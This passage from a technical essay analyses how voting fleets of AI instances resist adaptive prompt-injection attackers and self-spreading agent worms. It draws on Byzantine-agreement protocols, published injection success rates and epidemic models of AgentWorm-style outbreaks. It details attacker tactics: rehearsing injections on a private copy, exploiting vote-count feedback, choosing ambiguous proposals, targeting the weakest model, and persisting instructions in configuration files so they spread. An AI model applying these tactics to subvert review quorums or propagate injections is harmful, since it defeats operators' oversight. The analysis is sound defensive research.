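Suppose 1,001 instances vote on a bad change, and the attacker can read the votes and turn rejections into approvals. If the sound instances are split evenly, changing 32 votes is nearly always enough. If 60% of them reject the change, the attacker has to change about 101 votes on average. That rises to about 401 if 90% reject it, and 501 if they all do. Lago and colleagues call the distance between the fleet's average vote and the decision threshold the *clarity* of a case. When 90% reject the change and the threshold is 50%, the clarity is 0.4, so the attacker has to change about 0.4 × 1,001 votes.

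The coin-flipping result matters again when a question is so ambiguous that the margin is no larger than the random variation, about 1.6 percentage points for 1,001 voters. Copies of one model tend to find the same cases ambiguous, so an attacker who writes the proposal can look for one that divides them. An operator can make this strategy less useful by treating narrow results as undecided and passing them to a person.

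### Keeping the panel secret

An adaptive attacker can target a panel only after learning who is on it. Chen and Micali (2016), in *Algorand*, designed a public ledger of payments in which nobody else learns who the voters are until they vote:

1. The protocol publishes a random number, the seed, for each round.
2. Each user's computer combines the seed with a secret key. The result looks random, and nobody without the key can calculate it. If it falls below a threshold, the user is on the panel.
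3. A selected user sends a vote together with a credential, which proves to everyone that the selection was genuine.
4. A new panel, selected in the same way, carries out the next step.

Chen and Micali assume an attacker who can take over any user instantly, coordinate all the compromised users and, within limits, control when messages arrive. But the attacker learns a voter's identity only from the vote, and can't call that vote back. Voters destroy each single-use signing key after signing with it, so taking over a voter afterwards doesn't give the attacker a second vote. The protocol keeps working even if every step has an entirely new set of players, a property Chen and Micali call *player replaceability*. More than two-thirds of the users must be honest or, if anyone may join, honest users must hold more than two-thirds of the money.

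Secrecy removes the adaptive attacker's advantage over a fixed attacker. If the company's 1,000 instances secretly selected themselves, an attacker who could compromise 100 would have to choose them without knowing which had been selected.

However, self-selection makes the panel's size vary, which is a problem for small panels. If each instance has a 1.3% chance of selecting itself, the panel has 13 members on average. With a fixed quorum of seven, the attacker's 100 instances supply seven votes about once in 2,900 rounds, four times as often as with a panel of exactly 13. In about 5% of rounds, fewer than seven sound instances select themselves, so a good change fails. Larger panels vary less relative to their size, and Chen and Micali expect about 1,500 users to do the work for each block of payments.

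The attacker must also be unable to influence the seed. Chen and Micali warn that if the previous block of payments determined the next leader, an attacker with only one-thousandth of the players could try slightly different payments until it got the leader it wanted. The company would make the same mistake if it picked the panel by applying a public formula to the proposal's text. An attacker with 100 instances would need to try about 11,800 wordings, on average, to find one that gives it seven seats, and could then submit that version. The company can prevent this by generating the seed after it receives the proposal.

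### How the secret gets out

*Another Look at ALGORAND* (2019) questions two of Algorand's assumptions about users' behaviour. An attacker could pay selected users to announce their roles before they vote, and users might keep their old keys and sell them. An injection could persuade a model instance to disclose whatever is in its context without a bribe, so the keys belong in the software around the model. The operator's scheduler is another weak point, because if it tracks which instances are reviewing a proposal, anyone who can read its logs can identify them.

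Even when the selection stays secret, voters reveal themselves by voting. *Secret Quorums* (2024) points out that an attacker that is both rushing and strongly adaptive can then respond to a vote before the vote takes effect. The paper proposes hiding the voters' identities throughout the voting process.

An attacker who can erase votes in transit limits what a small panel can achieve. *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited* (Abraham, Chan and colleagues, 2018) proves that, against such an attacker, a group without a trusted counter needs a number of messages that grows with f². If the members send fewer, some member hears from so few others that the attacker can take over all of those senders and cut the member off. The paper's protocols need far fewer messages when sent messages cannot be erased, and they tolerate the compromise of just under half of the members if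 messages arrive on time.

Ordinary adaptive attackers can also interfere with message delivery. Many decentralised systems spread messages by *flooding*, in which each computer passes a message to a few random peers. Matt, Nielsen and Thomsen note in *Formalizing Delayed Adaptive Corruptions and the Security of Flooding Networks* that an attacker who can instantly take over all of the sender's peers stops the message from spreading. A company with a trusted counter can avoid most of these problems if every vote goes straight to the counter, which records it at once and refuses replacements.

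### Speaking once

*YOSO* ("You Only Speak Once"), by Gentry, Halevi and colleagues, turns Algorand's replaceable players into a general design. It distinguishes long-lived *machines*, which an attacker can identify and target, from *roles*, which each send one message and then disappear. Another mechanism assigns each role to a random machine and keeps the assignment secret until the role has sent its message. An attacker can still choose which machines to take over but cannot predict which roles they will be assigned, so a targeted attack has the same effect as a random one.

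Language models suit this design fairly well. Gentry and colleagues compare it to serverless computing, in which a cloud provider starts a small program for one task and removes it afterwards. An operator can likewise start an instance with an empty context, give it one proposal, record its vote and delete it, so a later attack on that instance achieves nothing. But the next instance has the same weights, system prompt and document store, so a compromise of any of these survives the deletion.

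Reviewers also cannot hold an ordinary discussion, because each can send only one message. A reviewer cannot answer a question about its vote, and it must put anything a later reviewer needs to know in that message. If the message contains private information, the sender has to address it to a reviewer whose identity is still secret. *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup* describes the channels this requires, which hide the recipient so that an attacker watching the network cannot target it.

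Gentry and colleagues require an uncompromised majority in every committee and rely on the assignment mechanism to provide it. In one mechanism they describe, a randomly selected machine secretly nominates another for a role. The role is compromised if either machine is. With 10% of machines compromised, that happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%, so a panel of 13 has a compromised majority about once in 190 draws, instead of once in 10,000 at 10%.

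### Electing numbers instead of members

King and Saia (2010), in *Breaking the O(n^2) Bit Barrier*, wanted all n members to reach Byzantine agreement without every member messaging every other. Their earlier protocol used a tournament of local elections to choose a small group of members. It worked only against an attacker whose targets were fixed in advance, because an adaptive attacker could wait until the final group was chosen and then take it over.

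The new protocol elects lists of random numbers. Each member creates a list and splits it into shares, so that anyone with more than half of the shares can reconstruct the list, and anyone with fewer learns nothing about it. Each time a list wins an election, the members who hold its shares split each share again, send the pieces to a larger group and erase the originals, so an attacker has to control more members to read or destroy the list. Taking over the list's author by then doesn't help the attacker. The members reveal the numbers only when the protocol needs them.

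This approach tolerates an adaptive, rushing attacker who controls just under a third of the members. The √n limit on coin flipping does not apply because it assumes the attacker can read everything, and here the members have private channels. King and Saia also assume that messages arrive within a known time and that members can reliably erase old shares.

| Design | What the attacker can do | What it must not be able to do | Compromised share tolerated |
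|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Micali | Take over any user at once; delay messages within limits | Predict the panel, recall a vote or recover a destroyed key | Under a third of users |
| Gentry and colleagues | Take over chosen machines | Learn a machine's role before it speaks | Under half of each committee |
| King and Saia | Take over members at any time; see incoming messages before replying | Read messages between sound members, recall messages or recover erased shares | Just under a third of members |
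| Abraham and colleagues | Take over any member at once | Recall a message or forge a sound member's signature | Just under half, if messages arrive on time |

King and Saia's protocol would save little compute in a fleet of language models. Each member sends roughly √n bits instead of n, but the fleet uses compute mainly to read the proposal, and every member still has to read it. The protocol also needs very large groups, since even the smallest in its tournament have (log n)³ members. In a fleet of 1,000, that is about 990 members if the logarithm is to base 2.

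### When choosing late gains nothing

An attacker gains nothing by waiting to choose targets if every instance votes and the fleet's guarantee covers every set of f compromised instances. In the original fleet of 13, with a trusted counter and a quorum of seven, six compromised instances can supply at most six approvals, whichever six they are and whenever the attacker takes them over. As before, this assumes that the sound reviewers all reject the change and that the attacker compromises no more than six different instances during the vote. Attackers who move between instances over a longer period are a separate problem.

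Abraham makes the broader point that the fixed model is always sufficient for deterministic protocols, which always do the same thing given the same inputs, because the attacker can work out beforehand everything that will happen during the run. Language models are not deterministic, but the argument about six approvals doesn't require them to be, because it holds however the compromised instances vote.

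An attacker who chooses targets during the attack regains an advantage if sound reviewers make random mistakes. Suppose each of the 13 reviewers has an independent 10% chance of approving a bad change, and the attacker can compromise four. A fixed attacker needs at least three mistakes among the other nine reviewers, which happens 5.3% of the time. A strongly adaptive attacker waits until all 13 have decided, then changes four rejections to approvals. It needs at least three mistakes among all 13, which happens 13.4% of the time. The operator can remove this advantage by keeping every vote secret until the counter has received them all. Otherwise, He and Yu's allowance for mistaken approvals, e, has to cover mistakes among all 13 reviewers instead of nine.

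The 1,000-instance fleet with a public panel of 13 tolerates only six compromised instances against an adaptive attacker who can act before the vote. The other 987 instances add protection only if the attacker has to choose its targets before it learns which instances are on the panel.

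## How well does adaptive prompt injection work against fleets?

The formal attacker models limit how many instances an attacker can take over and when, but they don't specify how a takeover happens. The best-known method is prompt injection, which an attacker can adapt in three ways. In the database example, the attacker can reword the comment containing the injection after an earlier version fails. They can aim it at a different reviewer or plant it in a different source, such as the document store. They can also choose a proposed change that the 13 reviewers are bad at judging.

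Researchers have extensively tested attacks that reword the injected prompt, but nearly always against a single agent. Few have directly tested an attacker who picks targets within a fleet, and the argument about hand-picked proposals is mostly theoretical. The conclusions about quorums below are therefore inferences from single-agent results.

### Rewording the injection

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of attacks that worked on earlier models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, using attacks adapted to each one. In one method, a program wrote candidate attacks, scored them, and used the best to write the next batch. More than 500 people also competed online to break defences by hand. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success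 rates near zero, but adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters injections while using tools. Fixed attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, but the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the search program.

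Filters that screen text for injections did little better. The search program beat three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. It had access to each filter's confidence score and used it to identify better wordings. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block legitimate notes.

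One of the 12 defences, MELON, resembles a fleet of two. It runs the same model twice on the same material, once with the user's request and once with a harmless request to summarise. If both runs try to take the same action, the instruction probably came from the material, and MELON raises an alarm. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know its design and 95% of the time when the attacker did, by finding injections that took effect only in the run with the user's request. Against a fleet that votes, the attacker instead wants every copy to react in the same way, which should be easier when the copies all receive the same request.

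These results show that successful attacks exist, but not how much computing they require, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a large amount. They also chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence, and they warn against comparing the defences. On a subset of the tests, the human competitors collectively beat every scenario while the search program beat 69%, so a low success rate for automated attacks may overstate a model's resistance. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier adaptive attacks that succeeded about half the time against eight injection defences.

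### How repeated attempts add up

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At 2% per attempt, the chance is 18% after ten attempts, about 50% after 35, and 87% after 100.

Real attempts are not independent, and published results show how far the formula can be off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that model's results in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, using attacks the firm considered very strong. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results for two later models. The figures for Opus 4.6 are from VentureBeat, which took them from the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes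 a model's abilities and risks. They apply to an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |
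| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The tests differ, so the table is not a fair ranking of the models. It does show that the formula's estimates are fairly accurate for 10 or 15 attempts but much too high for 100 or 200, most likely because some scenarios are easy to break and others resist almost every attack. In the Opus 4.6 test, the attacker had still failed in about a fifth of cases after 200 attempts. The formula therefore overstates the risk from an attacker who is limited to one task, but an attacker who can choose the task can avoid the resistant ones.

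Safeguards lowered the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The 2.0% rate for Opus 5 is for 15 attempts, so a single attempt against it is ten times less likely to succeed than in the 2% example.

Some published success rates don't show how an attacker's chances grow with repeated attempts. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of web-browsing environments and reported the share of all attempts that succeeded. The share was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Either rate could mean that the attacker eventually broke into most of the environments, if the successes were spread evenly, or into only a few weak ones.

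The most encouraging result is for Opus 5 as a browser agent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. That result is consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios, and outside attackers may find approaches that Anthropic's testers did not.

### A quorum must fall on the same decision

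An attacker needs only one successful injection to steal the database password, but needs seven reviewers to approve the same bad change to get it passed. Suppose an attacker submits 100 bad changes to 13 reviewers, with an injection that independently fools each reviewer 2% of the time. On average, the attacker gets 26 approvals in total, and each reviewer has an 87% chance of approving at least one bad change. But the chance that any of the changes gets seven approvals is about 2 in ten million.

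This protection disappears if a compromise lasts from one proposal to the next. If each successful injection writes an instruction into that reviewer's saved notes, about half of the reviewers are compromised after 35 submissions, and the attacker has roughly an even chance of controlling the vote. After 100 submissions, that chance is over 99.9%.

When earlier votes don't affect later ones, better wording helps the attacker far more than extra submissions do. The table shows how many submissions the attacker needs for a 50% chance of getting a bad change approved.

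| Success rate against each reviewer | One reviewer | Quorum of seven out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | about 350 million |
| 10% | 7 | about 7,000 |
| 30% | 2 | 11 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |

A limit on resubmissions would stop an attacker whose injection works 10% of the time, but it would do little against a 30% success rate unless it allowed only a handful of attempts.

### Practising on a copy

If the reviewers run on a model that anyone can rent or download, the attacker can refine the injection's wording on a private copy instead of on the fleet, where failed attempts might raise an alarm. Twenty trials are usually enough to tell an injection that works 70% of the time from one that works 30% of the time. The attacker then submits the better one once, and all 13 reviewers read it. By the earlier arithmetic for identical copies, a 70% success rate on one copy gives a 94% chance of capturing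 the quorum.

The practice copy won't match the reviewers exactly, because the attacker probably doesn't know their system prompt or the contents of their document store. This makes the attack less reliable, but nobody seems to have measured by how much for a voting fleet. Single-agent studies suggest that attackers can cope with such gaps. The competitors in Nasr and colleagues' study had only limited information and feedback from the system they were attacking. Chhabra and colleagues describe a study of web-browsing agents in which one piece of planted text could collect login details from many platforms.

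A fleet's vote counts can help an attacker refine an injection. If the company tells submitters that a change received three approvals out of 13, the attacker learns how well that wording works on 13 copies at once, and a new version that gets five approvals is probably better. If the company reports only that the change failed, the attacker learns much less from each submission. The search program's use of the filters' confidence scores suggests that detailed feedback helps the attacker, though that test involved filters, not votes.

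The importance of practice also makes average success rates hard to apply to a fleet. An average of 0.2% could mean that every injection has a 0.2% chance of fooling each reviewer, in which case 13 copies would almost never produce seven approvals for the same change. But it could also mean that one injection in 500 works every time and would fool all 13 reviewers. Testers can't tell which is true if they try each injection only once. To estimate the risk to a fleet, they would need to rerun each successful injection on many fresh copies.

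### Attackers who know the scoring rule

When instances exchange messages, a defence can look for any that behave differently from the rest. In *Securing Multi-Agent Systems Against Corruptions via Node Contribution Backpropagation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a defence against attackers who knew how it worked.

A separate language model gives each message between agents a mark of 1 if the receiver's next answer builds on it, −1 if the answer contradicts it, and 0 if the message makes little difference. At the end, each agent whose answer matches the group's final answer scores 1, and the others score −1. The defence then works backwards through the rounds to score earlier messages. For each message, it multiplies the mark for each receiver by that receiver's later score, then averages the results. Each agent's overall score is its average over all rounds. If that score differs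 from the other agents' scores by an average of 1.5 or more, the defence removes the agent's messages.

The researchers tested groups of GPT-4o agents on 100 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. In the flat layout, five agents discussed each question as equals. In the hierarchical layout, five agents answered and two others gave feedback. By default, the malicious agents argued plausibly for wrong answers. In the informed attack, they also knew the layout, the scoring rule and their neighbours' current scores, and could coordinate or give some correct answers to avoid detection.

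| Condition | Flat layout | Hierarchical layout |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, no attack | 88% | 89% |
| Correct answers, default attack, no defence | 76% | 79% |
| Correct answers, default attack, with defence | 86% | 87% |
| Correct answers, informed attack, with defence | 83% | 85% |
| Malicious agents identified, default attack | 91% | 93% |
| Malicious agents identified, informed attack | 81% | 82% |

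When attackers knew about the defence, the share of malicious agents that escaped detection roughly doubled, but the group's accuracy fell by only two or three percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that the defence often removed agents that had been misled, which limited the damage even when it missed the attacker. In a separate test, the attack reversed the marks, and the groups still answered 84% and 85% of questions correctly.

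A single GPT-4o agent answered 83% of the questions correctly by itself, so the informed attack wiped out the benefit of running five agents in the flat layout. The defence is only part of the reason accuracy fell so little, because malicious agents that sometimes give correct answers to hide themselves also do less harm. The study has no results for the informed attack without the defence for comparison.

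The informed attack is also weaker than the search attacks on single agents. Wu and colleagues told the malicious agents about the defence and let them work out how to evade it, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search program tried many versions of an attack and kept the ones that worked.

The scoring rule has a ceiling too. Suppose the 13 database reviewers discuss a proposal under this defence, and k compromised reviewers each score −1 while every sound reviewer scores 1. A compromised reviewer's average difference from the other 12 is

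2 × (13 − k) / 12.

With four compromised reviewers, this is exactly 1.5, so the defence catches them. With five, it is 1.33, and the defence catches none. With nine, it is 1.5 for the four uncompromised reviewers, so the defence removes them instead. If one injection captures all 13, they all have the same score and none stands out. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks by more agents than the Byzantine limit allows.

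The company could lower the threshold to catch larger groups, but it would lose useful messages. When Wu and colleagues lowered it from 1.5 to 1.3, the defence detected 96% of malicious agents, but the share of correct answers fell from 87% to 84%.

### Choosing the weakest instance

Wu and colleagues also changed the layout, the type of attack and which agents were malicious during a test. With the defence, the flat groups still answered 88% of questions correctly and the hierarchical ones 85%. The test is relevant to attacks that move around a fleet, but the researchers decided when to move the attack and to which agents. An adaptive attacker would choose the next target based on what happened to the last one.

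Single-agent tests show how much that choice could matter. VentureBeat reports that single attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time through a graphical interface, while all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment failed, even without added safeguards. Suppose one of the 13 reviewers works through a graphical interface and the others work in the restricted environment. The success rate for one attempt, averaged over the 13 reviewers, is 17.8% ÷ 13, or about 1.4%. But an attacker who wants the password can target the weak reviewer and succeed 17.8% of the time. The quorum is much safer, because that reviewer has only one vote.

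The success rate also depends on the model. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Schneier on Security. If the company replaced some Opus 5 reviewers with GPT-5.6 Sol for variety, an attacker after the password could target the replacements and succeed ten times as often. If seven of the 13 reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an injection that worked on all seven could pass a change without affecting the other six. This assumes that the benchmark rates carry over to reviewers reading database changes, which nobody has tested.

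### Choosing the proposal

An attacker may also gain by choosing carefully which proposals to submit to the fleet. He and Yu's limit on mistaken approvals, e, depends on which proposals the operator uses to measure it, and an attacker can submit atypical ones.

Suppose the company tests its 13 reviewers on 1,000 bad changes. No more than two reviewers approve any of the first 990, but nine approve each of the other ten. The company could truthfully say that e is two for 99% of bad changes. If it also allows for one unusable vote and has a trusted counter, the quorum formulas show that the fleet can tolerate four compromised instances. But an attacker who works out what the ten changes have in common can submit another like them and get nine approvals without compromising any of the reviewers.

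A limit that holds only on average guarantees nothing once the attacker chooses the proposal. He and Yu suggest that reviewers who do well on tidy policy changes may do much worse on ambiguous rollbacks, half-finished migrations or evidence phrased to mislead. An attacker could also wait for the provider to update the model, since the old measurements may not apply to the new version.

Testing more random proposals helps only up to a point. He and Yu note that a few hundred examples cannot support a claimed failure rate of one in a million. Even a much larger sample may contain few examples of the kind of change an attacker would choose.

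They therefore recommend testing on hostile cases, including poisoned evidence that every reviewer shares, ambiguous policies, injections that all reviewers read, and traps designed for one model family. Operators should also leave whole types of task out of the initial measurements, then use those tasks to check whether the limits still hold. If a live proposal falls outside the tested range, the system should pass it to a person.

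The software that applies that last safeguard checks things like the type of task, the model versions and the sources of evidence, but not how difficult a proposal is, so a hard case of a familiar type would pass. He and Yu proposed this testing programme but did not run it. The best evidence that difficulty varies enough to matter is indirect. In the tests with 100 or 200 attempts, attackers broke many scenarios but failed every time on others.

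Rewording and choosing the proposal are also more effective together. Suppose an injection fools each reviewer 30% of the time on a plainly bad change. If 13 reviewers decide independently, the change gets a quorum of approvals 6% of the time. An ambiguous bad change that each reviewer would approve 30% of the time without an injection also passes 6% of the time. If the attacker combines the two, and the injection fools 30% of the reviewers who would otherwise have rejected the ambiguous change, each reviewer approves with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51%. The change then passes about 53% of the time.

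## What happens when compromise spreads between instances?

In the attacks so far, the attacker had to deliver every injection, whether to one reviewer or to all 13 at once. Some injections also include instructions to pass them on. A compromised reviewer might repeat the text in a comment to the other reviewers, or save it in the shared document store. The number of compromised instances can then keep rising after the attacker has stopped.

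A fixed tolerance is misleading when compromise can spread. With a trusted counter, the 13 reviewers can tolerate six compromised ones, so a fleet with one compromised reviewer can tolerate five more. If that reviewer can compromise others, the operator needs to know how long it will take for the count to pass six.

### How much time a higher tolerance buys

Suppose each compromised instance compromises β others per cycle, where a cycle is any fixed period, such as one round of discussion. Early on, nearly every contact is with an uncompromised instance, so the number of compromised instances multiplies by 1 + β each cycle. Growth slows later because more contacts are with instances that are already compromised. The table includes this slowdown and shows the cycle in which the average number of compromised instances passes f, starting from one and with no recovery.

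| Initial β | 13 instances (f = 6) | 1,001 instances (f = 500) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |

A fleet with 77 times as many instances lasts only about three times as long. Reducing β from 2 to 0.2 makes either fleet last more than six times as long.

The extra time is useful only if somebody responds before it runs out. If β is 0.5 and the operator needs ten cycles to notice the attack, the fleet of 13 will already have failed, while the larger fleet will have about 56 compromised instances, far below its limit of 500.

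### The epidemic model

Epidemiologists describe such growth with the *reproduction number*, R. For a fleet, this is the average number of further instances that one compromised instance compromises. In the simplest case,

R = contacts × success per contact,

where the contacts are all those an instance makes while it is compromised. If it contacts four sound instances before the operator cleans it, and 40% of the attempts succeed, R is 1.6.

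When R is below 1, each generation of compromised instances is smaller than the last. One initial compromise leads to an average total of

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

in a very large fleet. The total is two for R = 0.5 but ten for R = 0.9, so an R just below 1 can still be enough to exceed a tolerance of six.

When R is above 1, the outbreak tends to grow, but it may die out early if the first few attempts happen to fail. If successes occur at random with R = 1.5, a chain that starts from one instance dies out about 42% of the time. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to AI agents and also concludes that R above 1 makes a large cascade possible but not certain.

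Now suppose the operator cleans a share γ of the compromised instances in each cycle, and an attack can compromise a cleaned instance again. Let x be the compromised share of the fleet.

1. A share x of all contacts is wasted on instances that have already fallen, so each compromised instance adds β(1 − x) new ones per cycle.
2. The operator removes γ per compromised instance in the same cycle.
3. The count rises while β(1 − x) is greater than γ and falls when it is smaller.
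4. The two are equal when x = 1 − γ/β, and the compromised share settles near that value.

An instance stays compromised for an average of 1/γ cycles, so R = β/γ and the compromised share settles near 1 − 1/R. If the fleet decides by majority, R must stay below 2 to keep that share below half. The operator can lower R by reducing contact between instances, making each attack less likely to succeed, or speeding up recovery, for example with restarts.

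If the 13 reviewers vote without exchanging messages or writing to anything the others read, they have no contacts, so R is zero. A single injection in the proposal could still reach all of them.

### AgentWorm

Self-spreading prompts date from 2024. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an attack called Morris II, or the AI Worm, spread between email assistants that stored incoming messages and retrieved them when writing new ones. Prompt Infection spread through direct messages between models.

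*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) describes a longer-lasting attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal AI agents with more than 40,000 active instances. The attack gets an agent to add instructions to a configuration file that the agent reads whenever it starts. These instructions direct the agent to carry out a harmful task and to pass the attack on to other agents it meets. They spread through web pages, add-on packages or direct messages.

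The researchers ran 2,250 trials on a private test system, 50 for each combination of five models, three routes and three harmful tasks. They counted a trial as successful only if the instructions remained in the file, ran after a restart and led the agent to pass them on. By that standard, 63% of trials succeeded. The rate was 84% for Minimax-M2.5, the most susceptible model, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5, the least susceptible. Add-on packages were the most effective route, at 82%.

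Some infected agents refused to carry out the harmful task but still spread the attack. When the researchers blocked the commands the tasks needed, no task ran, but 70% of agents still spread the instructions, compared with 76% without the block. An operator who watches only for harmful actions could therefore miss much of an outbreak. Confining all of an agent's file changes to a temporary container stopped the attack completely, because the instructions never reached the real configuration file.

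Zhang and colleagues then used the epidemic model to project what would happen to 40,000 agents. They assumed that each agent contacts five others per cycle and that operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. For Kimi-K2.5,

β = 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 and γ = 0.05.

The simple formula gives an infected share of 1 − 0.05/2.0 = 97.5%. The paper first converts the two figures into continuous rates, ln(1 + 2.0) ≈ 1.099 and −ln(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.051, which gives

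1 − 0.051/1.099 ≈ 95%.

In a fleet of 13, that would be about 12 compromised instances. If operators cleaned half of the infected agents in each cycle, the share would settle near 37%, or about five instances. A fleet of this size can tolerate six with a trusted counter but only four without one, so it would need the counter. Even then, random variation could sometimes push the number past six.

The 2.0 is the number of new infections per cycle, although the paper's charts label it R₀, the usual symbol for the reproduction number at the start of an outbreak. An infected agent lasts 20 cycles on average, so by the definition used here R is 2.0/0.05 = 40.

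### What the 95% depends on

The 40% comes from experiments, but the researchers chose the five contacts and the 5% recovery rate. Changing only the number of contacts makes little difference to the final infected share, because recovery is slow. With one contact per cycle instead of five, the share would still settle near 85%.

The rate of contact relative to the rate of cleaning matters much more. Suppose agents make five contacts a week, and the operator cleans half of the compromised ones each day. A compromised agent then lasts two days on average and makes about 1.4 contacts. If 40% of those contacts spread the compromise, R is 0.57 and the outbreak dies out. The same attack on the same model can therefore infect nearly all agents or almost none, depending on the contact and cleaning rates, which nobody has measured in a real fleet.

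The success rate per contact is also generous to the attacker. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight conversation turns each, and the first attempt on Kimi-K2.5 succeeded only 22% of the time. Zhang and colleagues expect real outbreaks to spread more slowly than in their tests, because real channels carry other messages that distract from the attack, and people may notice a strange request and intervene.

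The timing is also uncertain because the paper gives two estimates of the time to near-saturation for Minimax-M2.5, about five cycles and seven to eight cycles. Starting from one agent, growth by a factor of 5.2 per cycle would produce at most about 3,800 infected agents after five cycles, so the longer estimate is more plausible. Neither estimate can be converted into hours, because a cycle could last a minute or a week.

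### A few agents do most of the spreading

The model also assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. *Share-Borne AI Virus*, from September 2026, tests a less uniform setting. Each simulated person has an assistant with private memory, and the assistants cannot message one another. An infection spreads only when one assistant writes it into a file and another person asks their assistant to read that file.

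The main tests covered 36 simulated workplaces and social groups of three to 12 people, each run twice with each of four models. One poisoned file infected at least one assistant in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The file put the attacker's goal into the memory of 38% of assistants on GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The researchers then built three larger groups of 30 people, with up to 60 time steps and three poisoned files each, and ran each model once in every group. They traced most infections back to the file that probably caused them, which let them estimate R directly:

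| Model | Agents infected | R, infected by step 15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.68 |

R fell because the infected agents ran out of targets. In any fixed fleet where each instance can be compromised only once, the average number of onward infections per compromised instance must end up below 1, because every infection except the first has exactly one source. If one reviewer's compromise spreads to all 13, then 13 compromised instances have caused 12 infections, an average of 0.92. An operator who calculates R after the outbreak could therefore get a reassuring number for an attack that took over the entire fleet, so the early value is more informative.

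The number of infected assistants grew by roughly one every two time steps instead of multiplying. Assistants usually accepted the attack once they read an infected file, and in the smaller groups they did so 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18% to 55% of reads by clean assistants involved an infected file, so the flow of files limited the spread more than the models' resistance did.

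Spreading was also very uneven. Of all infected agents, 53% infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of onward infections. In one run, a single file directly infected 14 agents over 41 time steps. Including the infections those agents passed on, the file accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Cleaning the memory of the file's author would not have stopped the spread, because the file was still in circulation.

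When some agents spread an attack more than others, an outbreak is more likely to die out early but harder to contain if it reaches a well-placed agent. With the average spread and unevenness estimated for Kimi-K2.6, a standard calculation gives a 68% chance that an outbreak starting from one agent dies out. If all agents were equally likely to spread the attack, the chance would be 17%.

These values of R are rough because each early estimate rests on only 19 to 30 infected agents. In the Kimi-K2.6 estimate, one agent infected 19 others, and without it R would fall to about 1.4. The researchers designed the large groups so that outbreaks would not die out, so an R above 1 is weak evidence about ordinary offices.

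To prepare the attack, an AI agent searched for wording that worked on each model. This took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B, where calls to the model cost about $2, and 4,002 runs for GPT-5.6 Luna, where they cost about $199. The researchers stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 runs without reaching their goal, although GPT-5.6 Luna had seemed at least as resistant at that stage.

### Messages change as they spread

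A language model may summarise, reword or omit an instruction when passing it on, whereas a biological virus copies itself fairly accurately. If each copy is less effective than the last, R falls with each generation. Suppose every compromised instance makes four contacts, and the success rate falls from 50% to 30% and then 20%. R is then 2, 1.2 and 0.8, so the outbreak begins to shrink in the third generation.

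The main tests in *Share-Borne AI Virus* largely avoided this problem because infected assistants sent each new file to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the instructions. The researchers also tried the attack without a server, on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On average, this version put both the goal and the spreading instructions into 21% of assistants' memories, compared with 32% to 73% for the four models in the main tests. The different model accounts for some of that gap, but infected assistants also left the attack out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first step of the chain and about 65% at the next two.

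AgentWorm had a similar weakness. When each agent had to write out the instructions for the next, 74% of steps succeeded, and chains averaged 3.0 steps out of a possible five. When agents only had to recommend an add-on package, and the instructions didn't change, 96% of steps succeeded, and chains averaged 4.8 steps.

An attacker can prepare for these changes. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used one model to propose instructions, another to summarise and paraphrase them, and a third to judge whether they would still work. They report an attack that spread three steps across different agent programs without being adapted to each one. They withheld the names of the programs and the wording of the instructions while the developers worked on fixes.

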